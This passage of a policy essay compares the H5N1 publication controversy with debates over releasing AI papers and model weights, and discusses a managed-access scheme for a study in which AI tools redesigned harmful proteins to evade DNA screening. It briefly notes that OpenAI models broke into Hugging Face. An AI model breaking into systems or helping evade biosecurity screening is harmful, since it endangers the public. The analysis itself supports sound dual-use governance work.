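The 2026 policy is much stricter about experiments than about papers. It suggests that journals consider extra review for risky manuscripts but does not require them to remove anything. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves certain foreign countries or organisations.

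### How the dispute compares with machine learning

| | The H5N1 papers | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence of danger** | The natural virus had killed hundreds of people, but nobody knew whether the ferret results applied to humans | OpenAI found no misuse of GPT-2; outside tests confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking |
| **Ease of replication** | A reader needs expertise, live virus and a secure laboratory | A skilled group can rebuild some models within months, and anyone can copy published weights |
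| **Existing review body** | NSABB, created in 2004, could advise but not prevent publication | Conferences review some papers, while companies mostly judge their own releases |
| **Commercial stakes** | Small compared with careers, grants and scientific credit | Very large for companies with open models and companies with closed ones |
| **Output** | A description of an experiment | Papers are descriptions, but weights are a working tool |

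Virologists could not dismiss the danger of H5N1 as easily as critics of GPT-2 dismissed that model's risks, because the danger was also their reason for doing the research. Knowing whether the virus could spread among mammals would have had little value if it posed no threat of a pandemic. Many virologists still wanted the papers published in full. Better evidence that AI models are dangerous might therefore change some machine learning researchers' minds, but others could accept the evidence and argue that it makes sharing more urgent.

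The H5N1 work was hard to repeat in practice, which gave some protection even after publication. Someone who downloads a model's weights faces fewer obstacles, especially if the model is small. But a single successful misuse of a pandemic virus could do far more damage than most misuse of AI so far, and the virus would spread on its own. Easier replication therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is more dangerous to publish than a virology paper.

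The nearest equivalent in virology to a model's weights is a sample of the virus. American laboratories that held H5N1 had to follow a federal programme for dangerous pathogens, with regular inspections and security reviews. A virologist could consistently support publishing Fouchier's paper in full while wanting very few people to have his virus. The board's reversal is therefore a good precedent for publishing AI papers but a poor one for publishing weights. Redaction is also easier for a paper than for a model, because an editor can delete a paragraph, whereas Shevlane observed that a model has no separate harmful part to remove.

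Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, thinks AI companies have much weaker oversight than her own field. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she imagined virology laboratories behaving like AI companies, letting viruses escape into competitors' buildings while boasting about how dangerous they were. She wrote that virologists have to follow rules at every level from the institution upwards and may not take catastrophic risks. She has reason to defend her profession, and the accidents of 2014 and Epstein's count of four reviews suggest that the rules have not always worked well. But virologists had inspectors and an advisory board that machine learning researchers lacked.

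Her comparison concerns accidents, not publication. The debate in virology had also largely shifted from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety, as the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) noted in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*. Withholding a paper does not stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it. Similarly, OpenAI had not released the weights of the models that broke into Hugging Face, but this did not prevent the break-in.

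Commercial interests cannot explain most of the virologists' resistance, because the virologists had no product that depended on winning the argument. They argued that openness speeds up research, that the secret information had already spread, and that lists of approved recipients exclude newcomers. A machine learning researcher who makes the same arguments is not necessarily repeating an employer's position. But academic self-interest could explain the resistance in both fields, because both reward scientists for publishing, as Merton described. Comparing the two fields can help distinguish commercial motives from others, but not whether researchers believe in open science or want recognition.

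### Managed access for AI-designed proteins

Thirteen years after the H5N1 papers appeared, *Science* published a study by researchers who had themselves asked for limits. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, October 2025) reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software missed them. The team tested this only on computers.

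In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the study, describes how the team handled the discovery. They borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security and worked with DNA companies and others on a fix. The team spent ten months confidentially finding and fixing weaknesses, and published only after the improved screening was in wide use. When they consulted governments and biosecurity organisations about what to publish, some wanted full transparency so the work could be repeated, while others wanted restraint.

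*Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). The team then divided its data and code into levels by how dangerous they were. Researchers who want the sensitive parts apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and give their identity, employer and intended use. An expert committee decides who gets access, and approved researchers sign an agreement that can include a promise of secrecy. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft believes that no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

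This is close to what the American government had promised for H5N1 and failed to deliver in time. The lack of a workable system in 2012 was therefore a solvable problem, at least for data and code, and not a permanent argument against limits. The later case was also easier because the DNA companies could repair their software, whereas nobody could protect the world's population from a new flu virus as easily. The researchers in the later case also chose the limits themselves, while Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their papers when a government board surprised them with its call for limits.

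Wittmann and colleagues took a risk by withholding details, and their first submission failed as a result. But they gave up little in the end, since they published in a leading journal and Microsoft gained a reputation for responsibility. They also chose the organisation that controls access and gave it an endowment to run the system permanently, so that organisation is less independent of them than a public body would be. The case is good evidence that scientists and a major journal will accept limits that preserve credit and let others check the work, but weaker evidence of what they would accept if they had to make serious sacrifices.

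The limits did not cover the study's AI tools, which were open-source. Someone with enough skill could use them to look for similar weaknesses without applying to IBBIS, although the improved screening should make success harder. Racaniello's worry about unknown scientists also remains, since an applicant without a recognised employer may struggle to persuade the committee.

Horvitz hoped that other fields would copy the system, but it would protect a model's weights less well than it protects this study's data. Meta also approved applicants individually before sending them LLaMA, but one leak made the model public. A leak from IBBIS would do less harm as long as the repaired screening worked, whereas a company whose model leaked would have no comparable repair.
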